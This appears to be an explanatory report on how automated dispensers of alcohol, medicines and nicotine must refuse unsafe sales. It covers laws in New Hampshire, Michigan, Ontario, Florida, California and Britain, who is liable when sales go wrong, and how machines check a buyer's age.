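# How automated dispensers of alcohol, medicines and other regulated goods should refuse unsafe sales, and who is liable when they fail

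## Machines that sell regulated goods and the duty to refuse

Regulated goods are products that the law lets a seller supply only to certain people, in certain amounts or under certain conditions. They include alcohol, prescription medicines, tobacco, cannabis, ammunition and some toxic chemicals. Traditionally, a bartender, shop clerk or pharmacist has supplied these goods and refused some buyers as part of the job. An automated dispenser is a machine or software system that releases regulated goods, or authorises their release, without a person deciding each sale. The duty to refuse still applies, so whoever runs the dispenser has to find another way to meet it.

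CTV News' *Managing alcohol overconsumption with self pour technology* describes the Corktown Taphouse in Detroit, which has a wall of 76 taps that customers work themselves. A customer shows ID at the door, hands over a credit card and gets a wristband with a radio chip, which stops working after 32 ounces of beer, a little under a litre. Suppose a woman who has already poured 20 ounces holds her band to the reader at eleven at night. In a typical system of this kind, which RFID Journal's *iPourIt Serves Up 'Enhanced Customer Service' for Beer Drinkers* describes, the software matches the chip to her record, opens the valve because she is under the limit, and logs the pour to a tenth of an ounce.

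A bartender might have noticed that the customer needed three tries to find the reader, that she came in from another bar, or that her friend has been passing her his glass. *Intoxication Guidelines* (2025), from Liquor & Gaming NSW, the regulator in New South Wales, Australia, suggests that bar staff ask when a person arrived, whether drink had already affected them by then, and whether they smell of alcohol, and that staff talk to the person's friends. The tap detects none of this. It does measure the customer's total to a tenth of an ounce, which few bartenders could do, and the law in some places does not expect them to. The Queensland Government's *Signs that a person is unduly intoxicated* tells licensed venues that they need not count drinks but should watch the customer's speech, coordination, balance and behaviour.

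Corktown still relies on staff to judge whether customers are drunk. When a customer's wristband stops working after 32 ounces, she has to talk to a "wall ambassador". The owner, Ron Moore, says his staff look for glossy eyes, slowing down, stumbling and swaying before they switch the band back on. But they make this check only once every 32 ounces, whereas a bartender can check with every drink. If a customer arrives drunk, only the staff at the door and the wristband desk can stop her from pouring her first 32 ounces.

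### The kinds of machine

Dispensers differ mainly in how much staff see of the buyer. With a staff-activated table tap, customers order from an employee and then pour the drink at their own table. In Michigan one order can release up to 96 ounces, and the Michigan Liquor Control Commission, in *Self-Service Dispensing Equipment for On-Premises Liquor Licensees*, makes the licence holder and its staff responsible for monitoring what happens afterwards. A self-pour system works the same way, except that customers use a card or wristband instead of ordering. A vending cabinet keeps packaged goods behind a locked door that opens when the buyer has paid and passed whatever check the operator has installed, often with nobody else in the room.

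Robot bartenders mix drinks to order, and some also talk to customers. Adam, a countertop robot from Richtech Robotics, makes 65 to 70 drinks an hour and costs $180,000 with its table and equipment, according to Axios' *A restaurant robot might mix your next cocktail*. *The labor shortage is bringing Blade Runner to bartending* (Bove, 2022) describes Cecilia, an animated woman on a screen who takes orders, and Yanu, an Estonian robot arm. Yanu's maker was working with a partner on software to recognise customers' emotions, which he intended to use to improve conversation. The article does not mention using it to detect drunkenness.

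A pharmacy kiosk hands prescription medicines to patients under a pharmacy's control, typically after a pharmacist elsewhere has reviewed the prescription. A hospital dispensing cabinet is a bank of locked drawers on the ward. A nurse takes out the drug for a patient who may be in another room, so checking the nurse's identity does not establish whether the drug suits the patient. An online store never deals with the buyer in person, so the courier at the door may be the last person able to refuse the sale. An AI system that authorises prescriptions makes the decision a doctor would otherwise make, and a pharmacy acts on that decision and releases the medicine.

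### Four grounds for refusing

A seller may have to refuse a sale because the buyer is not entitled to the goods at all. For alcohol, entitlement usually depends on age. New Hampshire's statute on self-pour taps, *Self-Automated Pour Systems*, requires the licensee to check a government ID showing that the customer is 21 or over and that the name matches the one on the payment card. For a prescription medicine, entitlement requires a valid prescription for that patient.

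A buyer can also be entitled to the goods in general but in no condition to have them now, most obviously because of intoxication. Similarly, a pharmacist who supervises daily doses of methadone, an opioid used to treat addiction, may withhold the dose if the patient arrives drowsy or drunk.

The amount also matters. New Hampshire's taps may release no more than 32 ounces of beer or 10 ounces of wine each time staff activate the card, and a pharmacist will question a dose above the safe range or a refill requested two weeks early.

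The last ground for refusal is the buyer's probable use of the goods, as when an adult buys beer for teenagers waiting outside. The seller's legal duty tends to be lighter here. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Negligent Service of Alcoholic Beverages*, a bar that serves an adult who later gives drink to a minor elsewhere has not served the minor, unless a reasonably prudent person would know that this was likely to happen and illegal. The bar has no duty to investigate, but it cannot ignore obvious signs. Likely use matters much more with ammunition or poisons, since a single sale may be enough to kill.

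Whether a buyer is entitled to a product, and how much they may have, can mostly be checked against records such as a date of birth, a prescription or a running total. Software does this well if the records are accurate and the person wearing the wristband is the one it was issued to. A buyer's condition and intentions show in how the buyer looks and talks, which most dispensers cannot detect. New Hampshire's lawmakers divided the duties roughly along this line. The tap must automatically cut the customer off at the quantity limit, while the licensee must keep intoxicated customers away from it.

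### Duty of care, dram-shop law and "visibly intoxicated"

The state may punish a seller for serving the wrong person, and anyone the customer then injures may also sue for damages. In New South Wales, for example, a licensee or employee who supplies an intoxicated person faces a fine of up to A$11,000.

The second kind rests on a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1973 that a bar owed this duty to a drunk customer it had turned out onto a highway, where a car hit him. American courts were slower to recognize such a duty. Under common law, the rules judges build up case by case, most states did not hold alcohol sellers liable, on the reasoning that the drinking, not the selling, caused the injury. Dram-shop laws (a dram shop is a bar) changed this by making a seller liable for harm done by a customer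 who should not have been served. ALFA International's *Coglin's Law* (2023), a seminar paper for lawyers who defend such cases, traces these laws to the temperance movement of the late 1800s and attributes their later growth to the car. At least thirty states now have such statutes, which vary widely. Nevada and South Dakota exempt licensed sellers altogether.

Most of them apply only if the customer was "visibly" or "obviously" intoxicated when served. The Australian definitions are similar. In New South Wales a person is intoxicated if their speech, balance, coordination or behaviour is noticeably affected and it is reasonable to believe that alcohol is the reason. That definition does not mention the amount of alcohol in the blood, which can be high in someone who shows no signs of drunkenness. In 2017 a woman left a Moose lodge, a members' social club, in Newport, New Hampshire, fell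 asleep at the wheel and hit a car, killing two people aged 18 and 20. About two hours after the crash her blood alcohol concentration (grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, written as a percentage) was 0.12%, above the legal driving limit of 0.08%. The bartender, the ambulance crew and the nurse who treated her all saw no signs of intoxication.

In *Currier v. Newport Lodge No. 1236* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire left it to a jury to decide whether the bartender should have known anyway, from factors such as the number and strength of the drinks. She had poured the vodka by counting to three. When an investigator had her demonstrate, she poured three ounces, about two ordinary American measures, and conceded that her usual pour was stronger. A metered dispenser would at least have measured the drinks correctly.

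The Newport case raises the question of what a seller must have known to be liable. Under strict liability, the seller is liable whatever he knew. In 1884 an English court upheld a publican's conviction for serving a drunk customer and ruled that it didn't matter whether he knew the man was drunk. Under the alternative, the seller is liable only if he knew, or if a reasonable person in his place would have known. New Hampshire moved from the first standard to the second in 2010. *How New Hampshire's Reasonable and Prudent Person Standard Impacts Recent Liquor Law*, by the law firm Bernstein Shur, explains that the legislature added the "reasonable and prudent person" wording to the state's licensing offence after a finding that the older version imposed strict liability. Illinois and Alabama are closer to strict liability in civil claims. According to ALFA International, an injured person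 there need only show that the alcohol provided to the customer caused or contributed to the injury.

Under strict liability, the machine's sensors make no difference to whether the operator is liable. Under the knowledge standard, liability depends on what a reasonable person would have known, so the operator of an unattended machine could argue that nobody was there to see the customer sway. The obvious reply is that a prudent seller would have put somebody there. New Hampshire's self-pour statute comes close to making that a legal requirement, since it requires constant video monitoring and a tap in plain view of the public. CTV News presents Corktown's wristbands as ensuring that the owner is not liable if a customer drives home drunk, which is too strong as a general claim. In Texas, for instance, the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission's *Self Pour Systems* (2019) leaves the permit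 holder responsible for judging that the customer is of age and sober, at the first order and at every later one.

### Wrongful sales and false refusals

A dispenser can make a wrongful sale, which it should have refused, or a false refusal, which turns away a buyer entitled to the goods. Neither error by itself determines who is liable. In many states, a seller can serve a dangerously drunk person who shows no sign of it and owe nothing. The New South Wales regulator tells bar staff that they may refuse service on a reasonable belief "even if you are wrong", so long as the reason is not discriminatory.

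Making a machine stricter reduces wrongful sales but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose a beer dispenser used a camera and software to score how drunk each customer looked, from 0 to 10, and refused anyone above a cut-off. Drunk customers would score higher on average than sober ones, but the groups would overlap. A drunk man practised at holding himself steady might score 3, and a sober man with a limp might score 5. With the cut-off at 6, the machine serves both, and the sale to the drunk man is wrongful. With the cut-off at 4, it refuses the sober man and still serves the drunk one. With the cut-off at 2, it refuses both, along with sober customers who are merely tired or exuberant.

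Regulators also have to draw such a line, and they draw it in different places. New Zealand's *Intoxication assessment tool* (2023) counts people as intoxicated when at least two of four things are evidently affected: appearance, behaviour, coordination and speech. In Liquor Control Victoria's *Intoxication Guidelines* (2023), one sign, such as being loud, is enough to raise the question, but staff then consider whether alcohol is the cause. They recall how much they and their colleagues have seen the person drink and whether the person smells of alcohol. Unlike moving the line, this step adds information, which can reduce both errors at once. A self-pour tap already records what the customer has poured, and staff can supply the signs. Neither is very useful alone, because thirty-two ounces affects a large man who has just eaten differently from a small woman on medication, and a sway may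 have nothing to do with drink.

Wrongful sales harm the buyer and often strangers, like the two people in the car outside Newport. The victims of false refusals are easier to overlook. An Irish pub agreed to pay €3,500 to a man with a brain tumour whose limp the staff took for drunkenness, as The Irish Times reported in *Pub to pay brain injured man €3,500 after asking him to leave*. He was there to celebrate the end of his rehabilitation. The staff asked him to leave even after he told them about his disability, so human staff do not always prevent false refusals either. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, which represented him, has since complained in *Urgent Change Needed to Laws on Discriminatory Access to Licenced Premises* that customers in his position have to bring their cases in the District Court, which makes their rights very hard to enforce. People with some medical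 conditions are more exposed to these errors. The New South Wales regulator's examples of conditions that can be mistaken for drunkenness include diabetes, epilepsy, stroke and acquired brain injury.

Every refusal costs the operator a sale, but wrongful sales lead to fines and lawsuits far more readily than wrongful refusals do. A machine's log also records a refusal without recording whether it was wrong. Leaning towards refusal is defensible for alcohol, because a person wrongly turned away suffers an indignity, sometimes a serious one, but does not need the drink. A patient wrongly refused by a medicine kiosk, however, may go without insulin or an epilepsy drug, which can be as deadly as the wrong dose. Refusing medicines in cases of doubt is therefore safe only if the patient can quickly reach a pharmacist who can review the decision.

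## Where unattended sales are allowed and which refusals the law requires

Anyone installing a dispenser must find out whether the law allows that machine in that place, whose licence covers its sales, and which buyers it must turn away. The answers are rarely all in one document. A liquor code may ban vending machines in one section, license the bar in another, and forbid sales to minors and drunk customers in a third. The section on forbidden sales is usually written for human sellers.

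States also start from opposite defaults. Michigan forbids any machine that serves alcohol directly to a customer in a licensed bar, with listed exceptions, so an operator there has to find an exception that fits the machine. In Florida, a court ruled in 2020 that the state's alcohol agency could not declare a beer machine unlawful when none of the statutes it relied on prohibited one. An operator there has to make sure that no prohibition applies to the machine.

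### New Hampshire, clause by clause

New Hampshire has a statute specifically for self-pour alcohol systems, section 178:22-a of its liquor laws, in force since 13 September 2025. Only a business already licensed to serve alcohol for drinking on its premises may run the taps, and each pour counts as a sale by that licensee to the customer. The company that built the tap or hosts its software is not a party to the sale. The licensee must notify the liquor commission before customers use the system, but the statute does not require the commission to approve the machine.

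Before handing over a wristband or card, the licensee must check the customer's ID against her payment card or app, log the check, keep the log for three years and make it available to inspectors. Matching the names makes a borrowed ID less useful, because a 19-year-old with her cousin's driving licence would also need the cousin's bank card. The statute lets a "designee" of the licensee make the check but does not define the word. A clerk on a video link could plausibly qualify. It is much less clear whether an ID-scanning kiosk could, so an operator planning to use one would do well to ask the commission first.

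A tap responds to the wristband and cannot detect that it has changed hands. The statute therefore allows each customer one active device at a time and requires the licensee to ensure that nobody shares one. Enforcing the ban on sharing depends on people and cameras. The system must be in the main dining room or lounge, under the licensee's constant watch. Video must run whenever the premises are open, and the licensee must keep the footage for 60 days and give it to the commission or the police on request. The statute does not specify whether someone must watch the video live, but since the licensee must also monitor the area constantly, relying on a camera that only records would be risky.

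Besides enforcing the volume limit, the tap stops working when a customer's credit runs out. It must also prevent a switch from beer to wine within one activation, so that nobody can collect the full allowance of each. Devices stop working when legal serving hours end or the premises close, whichever comes first. A customer who reaches the volume limit must show ID again to continue, and the licensee may not reactivate her device until she has drunk or disposed of most of the previous serving. Customers who paid in advance can get a refund for what they did not pour, which removes one reason to finish the allowance.

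The statute leaves the licensee to keep drunk customers off the tap but does not specify how. It requires no sensor or breath test, and it requires ID at reactivation without mentioning sobriety. The licensee can comply by withholding the wristband or switching it off, and the statute requires that it be able to deactivate any device at any time. The software should therefore let a barman who sees a customer sway find her wristband and deactivate it within seconds, from wherever he is standing. If the only control is on a computer in the back office, she may have filled another glass before he gets there.

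The licensee must also calibrate the system at least every 30 days, so that each ounce it registers is "precisely" one ounce poured. If a meter registers only 0.9 ounces per ounce poured, a tap set to stop at 32 ounces will release about 35.6. Customers who pour up to the cutoff would then exceed the legal limit, while the log showed them within it. The person who calibrates the system must sign a record, the licensee must countersign it, and it must stay on the premises for a year. The commissioner must also adopt rules on how much a customer may spend and pour, so an operator has to read those rules as well as the statute.

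### Michigan's exceptions and Ontario's servers

Michigan reached a similar result more slowly. In 2012 a casino asked to install taps that a trained server would have to activate before customers could pour. The National Law Review reports that the state's liquor commission refused, ruling that any machine from which customers pour their own alcohol is a vending machine, whether or not it takes money. Alcohol vending machines were legal only in hotel bedrooms.

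The Michigan Liquor Control Commission then considered a change. At its hearing (Michigan Liquor Control Commission, 2015), a speaker with public-health concerns asked whether the proposed device was "like a pop machine," and how staff would stay in contact with someone who had ordered up to 96 ounces. The rule that took effect in December 2016, the Michigan Administrative Code's *Dispensing equipment, furniture, or fixtures*, allowed beer and wine taps at a customer's table if an employee took the order, verified the customer's age and decided the customer could be served. The National Law Review pointed out a gap in the rule at the time. The employee checks whoever is at the table when the order goes in, but a 20-year-old may sit down ten minutes later, or one person may drink most of what was meant for four.

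In July 2022 the Michigan Legislature replaced the rule with a statute, now section 552 of the *Michigan Liquor Control Code of 1998*. The statute keeps the general ban on machines, with exceptions for hotel rooms, table taps and, for the first time, wall taps that customers activate with a key card. It addresses the latecomer problem only in general terms, by requiring the licensee or its staff to monitor consumption as well as sale and service. A wall tap may pour at most 16 ounces of beer at a time, and an employee must reactivate the card after every 32 ounces. Whoever supplies or reactivates a card must comply with the section of the code on serving minors and drunk customers, so in effect an employee must decide whether to refuse a customer at the time of handing over the card.

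Michigan also handles card sharing differently from New Hampshire. The card must stay attached to the customer at all times by a necklace, bracelet or similar fastening, but section 552 does not mention video or matching ID to a bank card. A bracelet is cheaper than a camera and works without anyone watching, though it does not stop a customer from pouring a beer and handing it to a friend.

Installing a wall tap also exposes a bar to higher fines for drinks its bartenders pour by hand. The Michigan Liquor Control Commission may fine a licensee with such a machine up to $2,000 for each sale to a minor or an intoxicated person, even if a bartender poured the drink. The commission describes this as double the usual maximum. Its published summary also says that customers at wall taps must order from an employee, although section 552 imposes that condition only on table taps. An operator in Michigan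 would be safer following the summary, since the commission imposes the fines.

When the 2022 bill passed, its sponsor, Senator Jim Runestad, said that Michigan was joining 45 other states that allowed self-dispensing technology, according to WCSX's *Michigan Residents Can Now Pour Their Own Beer at the Bar* (2022). The figure comes from a politician supporting his own bill, and it is not much help to someone deciding what to install because "allowed" covers very different machines.

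Ontario requires a server to control every order from an automated alcohol dispenser. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) set minimum requirements for server-initiated systems in 2011, and AGCO's *Server-Initiated Automated Alcohol Dispensing Systems* (2017) lists ten. The tap is off at the start of each order. A server sets the amount and turns the tap on, and the system records the server's identity. When the customers have drunk that amount, the system shuts off and they cannot restart it. The server must also be able to shut it off early if a customer's condition calls for it.

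The system may run a tab but may not take payment, including prepaid credit, directly from the customer. That appears to rule out a tap that accepts prepaid wristbands, which New Hampshire provides for. It also helps explain how these systems can be allowed when AGCO's *Safe and Responsible Sale, Service and Delivery of Liquor*, part of the current standards, flatly prohibits bars from selling or serving liquor from a vending machine. The standards' list of definitions does not include "vending machine." On a natural reading, a tap that a server starts and that takes no money is not a vending machine, but the maker of a system that operates more independently would need the regulator's view before selling it in Ontario.

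The record-keeping rule is the most useful part of the Ontario model. The system must track a table's total consumption across rounds, payers and servers, and any server, manager, inspector or police officer must be able to see the total. In an ordinary bar, a waiter who takes over a table may not know how much the group has already drunk. Ontario's rule prevents that, although a group total does not show who drank what. The regulator also treats taps in private dining rooms, karaoke rooms and other enclosed spaces as potentially riskier than taps in open view. For a riskier site it may add conditions, such as a mechanical cut-off that stops the flow until a server has assessed the customers.

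### Shops with a checkout but no cashier

California's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2013 that shops could not sell alcohol at self-checkouts. Beverage Law's *California Grocers Association v. ABC, Part 1* (2013) explains that the ban applied even where an employee checked the buyer's ID face to face before the purchase. Washington State allowed such sales the same year. Its law, summarised in the Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board's *Fact Sheet*, requires the system to automatically monitor attempts to buy liquor and an employee to step in to verify ID.

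Washington and California both require a person to look at the buyer, so their rules differ less than they seem to. Washington accepts one look when the machine flags the bottle, while California requires a cashier to conduct the whole sale. Alcohol Justice, a campaign group opposing a bill to legalise self-checkout sales in California, argued that a clerk checks for visible intoxication and other signs of an illegal or dangerous sale as well as age, and deters young shoplifters. The point about intoxication has some force, because an employee called over to check a driving licence may glance at the card and go back to the next customer. Washington's mandatory intervention is for verifying identification, and the state's fact sheet does not mention sobriety.

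### The Florida beer machine

La Galere Markets, of Doral, Florida, ran small self-checkout shops in large residential buildings and wanted to sell beer and wine in them, usually with no clerk on site. Only residents could enter, using a key fob. To buy alcohol, a resident would first enrol by showing government ID that proved she was at least 21, and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, would confirm her identity at each purchase. The plan also included video surveillance, electronic payment and transaction records, and building staff would let state inspectors in, according to Libation Law Blog's *Florida’s Beer Vending Case*. These safeguards check age and identity thoroughly, but they would not detect that a resident was drunk unless someone was watching the video.

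Before installing the machines, the company asked Florida's Division of Alcoholic Beverages and Tobacco for a declaratory statement, an agency's formal answer on how the law applies to a particular plan. In December 2017 the Division replied that it knew too little about the sites and the applicant to say whether a shop would qualify for a licence, but that ten provisions of the state's alcohol law ruled out the plan in any case. The legislature had never authorised alcohol sales through automated machines, and the Division read the law as a framework for keeping alcohol from people under 21.

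La Galere appealed, and on 31 January 2020 Florida's First District Court of Appeal, in an opinion by Judge Rowe, reversed the Division on all ten provisions. The court's central finding, quoted in Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida court opens door for beer, wine automated dispensing machines*, was that none of the provisions ruled out such sales by its plain wording. The ban on selling to people under 21, for example, does not require every sale to happen face to face. The court also did not accept that the Division's general power to supervise alcohol sales amounted to a prohibition.

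Alcohol trade associations had joined the case on the Division's side. According to GGB News' *Florida condo machines would vend alcohol*, they argued that the legislature should decide whether alcohol could be sold with no human supervision on site, and that approving this scheme would lead to less sophisticated ones, such as beer sold straight from a distributor's warehouse and monitored only by technology. La Galere replied that the state already allowed hotel minibars, which no employee supervises. Michigan makes the same exception, and Ontario has a separate minibar licence. But hotel staff have usually met the guest at the front desk, and a minibar holds only a few drinks, so the comparison is limited.

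The associations' worry about cheaper imitations is their stronger argument. The court found only that the cited statutes did not forbid the machines. It did not approve or require La Galere's fingerprint check, so its reasoning applies equally to a machine with a worse check. Another operator would still commit an offence by selling to a 20-year-old, and could not use certain legal defences open to a shop that checks ID in person.

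Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the ruling. In Florida Bar Journal's *The Florida Alcohol Beverage Law*, Louis Terminello reads it and two other decisions from the same period to mean that whatever Florida's alcohol law does not explicitly prohibit is probably allowed. Terminello was counsel in the other two cases and part-owns the nightclub business that won them. Glover Law's *Appeals Court Opens Door to Alcohol Vending Machines* notes that the court considered only the ten provisions the Division had cited, so others might still prohibit or restrict such machines. The narrower reading is the better one to rely on, because the court expressly left that possibility open. The court also granted no licence and left in place the Division's finding that it had too little information to judge the sites. An operator who copied La Galere would still need a licence covering each shop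 and a way for inspectors to get in.

### Medicines and the remote pharmacist

Legislatures can set detailed conditions for unattended sales, as Florida did for pharmacy kiosks. In the same year as the La Galere decision, it passed a law letting community pharmacies dispense medicines through automated systems, which until then had served hospices, long-term care homes and prisons. Pharmacy Times' *Florida Authorizes Use of Automated Dispensing Systems* (2021) lists the conditions. The pharmacy must control the system and tell the state board its location. A pharmacist must be available to advise the patient before the machine releases anything, though the patient can decline. The machine may not hold controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal restriction because they can be abused or cause dependence. This is the simplest refusal to enforce, because a kiosk cannot release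 a drug it does not contain. The state pharmacy association objected that the law let kiosks operate away from the pharmacy with no other health professional on site, and let pharmacists living outside Florida oversee them.

Colorado allows kiosks to dispense controlled substances only at the same location as a pharmacy registered with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Prescription drugs* requires a pharmacist to review the prescription and authorise the release before a kiosk dispenses any drug, whereas a self-pour tap serves anyone with an active wristband until something stops it. The pharmacist can do this from elsewhere. The pharmacy is solely responsible for the system's security, operation and maintenance, and the law treats every drug the kiosk releases as dispensed by that pharmacy.

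Kiosks are allowed only at the pharmacy's registered address, a medical facility or a practitioner's office. A pharmacy inside a shop, such as a supermarket, may run its kiosk only while the pharmacy counter is closed.

In California, a pharmacy may not start using a patient kiosk until the state board has licensed that kiosk, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *ADDS Frequently Asked Questions* (draft, 16 April 2026). Patients must have agreed in writing to use the kiosk, which must identify each patient and release only that patient's medicines. The first time a patient receives a drug this way, a pharmacist licensed in California must talk to the patient over a two-way video link. A telephone call made before the medicine goes into the kiosk does not count. A kiosk in a doctor's office may serve only that practice's patients. The board refers pharmacies to the federal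 rules on controlled substances.

The draft also covers failures that the alcohol statutes largely omit. The pharmacy needs written procedures for getting medicines to patients when the kiosk breaks down or runs out. If a kiosk gives a patient the wrong drug or quantity, the pharmacy must review the error and send the record to the board within 30 days of finishing the review. Errors that staff catch before the patient receives the drug are exempt. New Hampshire's statute has no equivalent requirement. A bar must give inspectors its video and ID log when they ask, but it does not have to report that a tap served a customer who should have been cut off.

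Since 1 January 2026, California has exempted hospital pharmacies from licensing dispensing cabinets that doctors use to send emergency patients home with medicine, in limited circumstances such as when the hospital pharmacy is closed and no pharmacist is available. The supply must be no more than the patient needs until an outside pharmacy is accessible, and never more than 72 hours' worth. The change allows lighter checks so that patients who might otherwise go a night without medication can get it quickly.

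### Nicotine

US federal rules (21 CFR part 1140) allow a retailer to sell cigarettes, smokeless tobacco or vapes from a machine only in premises where nobody under 21 is present or allowed to enter at any time. The retailer must therefore turn away anyone under 21 at the entrance. The Food and Drug Administration raised the age from 18 in 2024. A bar that admits families for lunch cannot have such a machine, even if the machine scans IDs reliably. State or local law may be stricter.

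Britain bans tobacco vending machines even in venues that check ages at the door. England's ban began in October 2011, and the rest of the United Kingdom had followed by 2013. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2024, extends the ban to vapes and other nicotine products. Anyone planning a vape machine in Britain should therefore assume it will be illegal and check when the wider ban takes effect.

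The table below compares the main arrangements. Where it lists a person, that person's work is part of what makes the machine lawful.

| Machine and place | Who must be present | Refusals required |
|---|---|---|
| Self-pour tap, New Hampshire | Licensee or designee to check ID and issue the device; licensee monitoring the area constantly | Under 21; ID not matching the payment method; second or shared device; intoxicated customer; volume limit reached; outside legal hours |
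| Wall tap, Michigan | Employee to supply and reactivate the card and to monitor drinking | Minor; intoxicated customer; spirits; more than the set volume before reactivation |
| Table tap, Michigan | Employee to take the order and monitor drinking | Minor; intoxicated customer; spirits; more than 96 ounces per order |
| Server-initiated tap, Ontario | Server to set the amount and start each order | Customer whose condition warrants stopping; anything beyond the amount set; payment direct to the machine |
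| Liquor at self-checkout, Washington | Employee to verify ID | Buyer whose ID the employee has not verified |
| Liquor at self-checkout, California (2013 ruling) | Cashier at a staffed checkout | Every sale at a customer-operated checkout |
| Unattended beer and wine shop, Florida | No clerk required by the provisions the court considered; other rules may apply | Under 21; any sale outside the terms of the licence |
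| Pharmacy kiosk, Colorado | Pharmacist, who may be remote | Anything a pharmacist has not authorised; controlled substances away from a federally registered pharmacy |
| Pharmacy kiosk, Florida | Pharmacist within reach by a communication link | All controlled substances |
| Patient kiosk, California | Pharmacist on two-way video the first time a drug is dispensed | Patient who has not consented in writing; unidentified patient; first supply without a consultation |
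| Nicotine machine, United States (federal rule) | Whoever keeps under-21s out of the premises | Every sale in premises that people under 21 can enter |
| Tobacco machine, United Kingdom | Not applicable | Every sale |

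## Checking the buyer's age and identity

Almost every rule on unattended sales depends on the seller being able to find out the buyer's age. A shop clerk looks at the customer, asks for an ID card if she seems young, and compares the photo with her face. A machine can scan the ID card and match it to the buyer's face or payment card, or it can accept a digital proof of age from a certified provider. Both methods rely on a date of birth that someone has already checked. A machine can also estimate age from a camera image without a document, but that measures only how old the buyer looks.

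### Scanning a document

The buyer puts a driving licence or passport on a reader. Software reads the date of birth, works out the age and checks that the document has not expired. These checks show only that the card belongs to somebody of legal age. To check that the buyer is that person, a camera photographs her face and software compares the picture with the portrait on the card, which is called one-to-one matching. The operator or manufacturer sets the similarity score above which the machine accepts the match. If that score is too low, the machine may accept the owner's younger sister, and if it is too high, it may refuse the owner because she has aged ten years since the photo.

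A shop in Austin, Texas, sells gummies, drinks and pre-rolled joints containing THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, from a vending machine. According to Kiosk Marketplace's *Smart vending machine uses facial recognition to verify age for THC products* (2025), the buyer scans their face and a government ID, and the machine charges the payment card and releases the product only if the face matches the ID. Charging the card after the check is sensible because a refused buyer has no money to reclaim.

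New Hampshire's name match needs no camera, but a teenager who borrows both cards will pass. Face matching would probably catch him, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that one-to-one matching still performed unevenly across demographic groups in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At an unattended cabinet, a failed match can turn away an adult with her own genuine licence, so the machine needs a way to pass the sale to a person who can look at her and the card.

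### Utah's marked cards

An ID can also show that an adult is barred from buying alcohol. Since January 2026, Utah courts have been able to designate someone an "interdicted person", for example after an extreme drink-driving offence, and the state then issues that person a licence or ID card with "No Alcohol Sale" across the top. Biometric Update's *Utah’s new liquor law mandates ID checks for every alcohol purchase* explains that the state at first required ID for every purchase because a seller cannot spot a marked card unless every customer shows ID.

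The legislature narrowed that rule within three months. According to *Utah Legislative Changes to the 100% ID Law Requirements* (2026), from the state's alcohol department, Utah DABS, bars, taverns, and grocery and convenience stores selling beer must still check everyone's ID. Bars and taverns must also scan every ID at the door. Restaurants need only check and scan the ID of alcohol customers who look 35 or younger, so a 50-year-old man barred from buying alcohol may never have to show ID there. Shops must scan IDs for kerbside and drive-through pickups but not for sales inside the store.

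A barred buyer can also use a passport, which carries no mark. Since May 2026 Utah has accepted foreign driving licences too. The state tells sellers to look for the wording on the card, but Biometric Update's list of what a scanner may show staff, which includes name, age, birth date and expiry, does not mention the mark. A vending cabinet or self-checkout in Utah that reads only the date of birth could therefore sell to someone a court has barred and record a successful check.

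### Digital proof of age in England and Wales

Pubs and shops in England and Wales have been able to accept digital proof of age for alcohol since 15 September 2026. Until then, ID had to carry a hologram or ultraviolet feature, which in practice meant a physical document, as the law firm TLT explains in *Digital age verification now in force* (2026). The change covers services on a government register, and the operators of those services undergo regular independent audits.

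Suppose a 22-year-old man wants to use his phone to prove his age when buying wine. He first enrols with a provider, which verifies his identity to at least the "medium" level of confidence in government guidance and gives him a digital proof of age to keep in an app. At the shop he presents the phone, and the shop's terminal uses a registered service to check electronically that the proof is genuine. The service must also check that the proof belongs to him. *How can a business be confident that a digital proof of age...* (2026), from the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), describes two ways of doing this. Software can compare a live image of his face with one taken when he enrolled. Or he can enter a PIN, and the service can send his photo to the shop's screen, where an assistant compares it with his face.

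A shop assistant is not allowed to accept the proof just by looking at the buyer's phone because, according to OfDIA, generative AI makes convincing imitations easy to produce. The PIN method also needs somebody behind the counter, so an unattended machine would have to use the face comparison or something equally secure.

Even a perfect age check would not make a wholly unattended alcohol sale lawful. OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) allows digital proof of age at self-checkouts but rules out leaving them completely unsupervised, because the licensee must still refuse drunk customers and adults buying for children. The same duties would apply to a beer cabinet in a hotel corridor, so its operator should expect to have to supervise it too.

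Using a registered provider does not guarantee that a shop complies. The licensee needs an agreement with the provider and has to check that the whole arrangement meets the licensing conditions. Some premises also have their own older conditions. TLT gives the example of a licence with a list that begins "the only forms of acceptable ID are", which the licensee would have to vary before accepting ID on a phone. Shops do not have to accept digital ID, and the Association of Convenience Stores, in *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*, did not expect most of them to have the technology when the rules took effect.

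### Estimating age from a face

Age estimation software produces an estimate, such as 23.4 years, from a photograph of a person's face, without needing to identify them. The machine compares the estimate with a threshold and either allows the sale or requires better evidence of age.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) at NIST tested six age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million government photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On the visa photographs, the best algorithm's average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. They warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age check, because it does not show how many people's ages the software greatly overestimates. The average also includes errors that do no harm in an off-licence, such as misjudging a 45-year-old's age by six years.

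Because of the size of these errors, a machine that must refuse under-18s asks everyone who looks under 25 for ID. Human sellers in Britain commonly follow the same policy, known as Challenge 25. To show the effect of this buffer, the table below gives the share of buyers whose estimated age reaches the threshold, so that the machine would not ask them for ID. It assumes that estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years.

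| True age | Threshold 18 | Threshold 25 | Threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% | 2% |
| 26 | 98% | 60% | 30% |
| 30 | over 99% | 90% | 70% |

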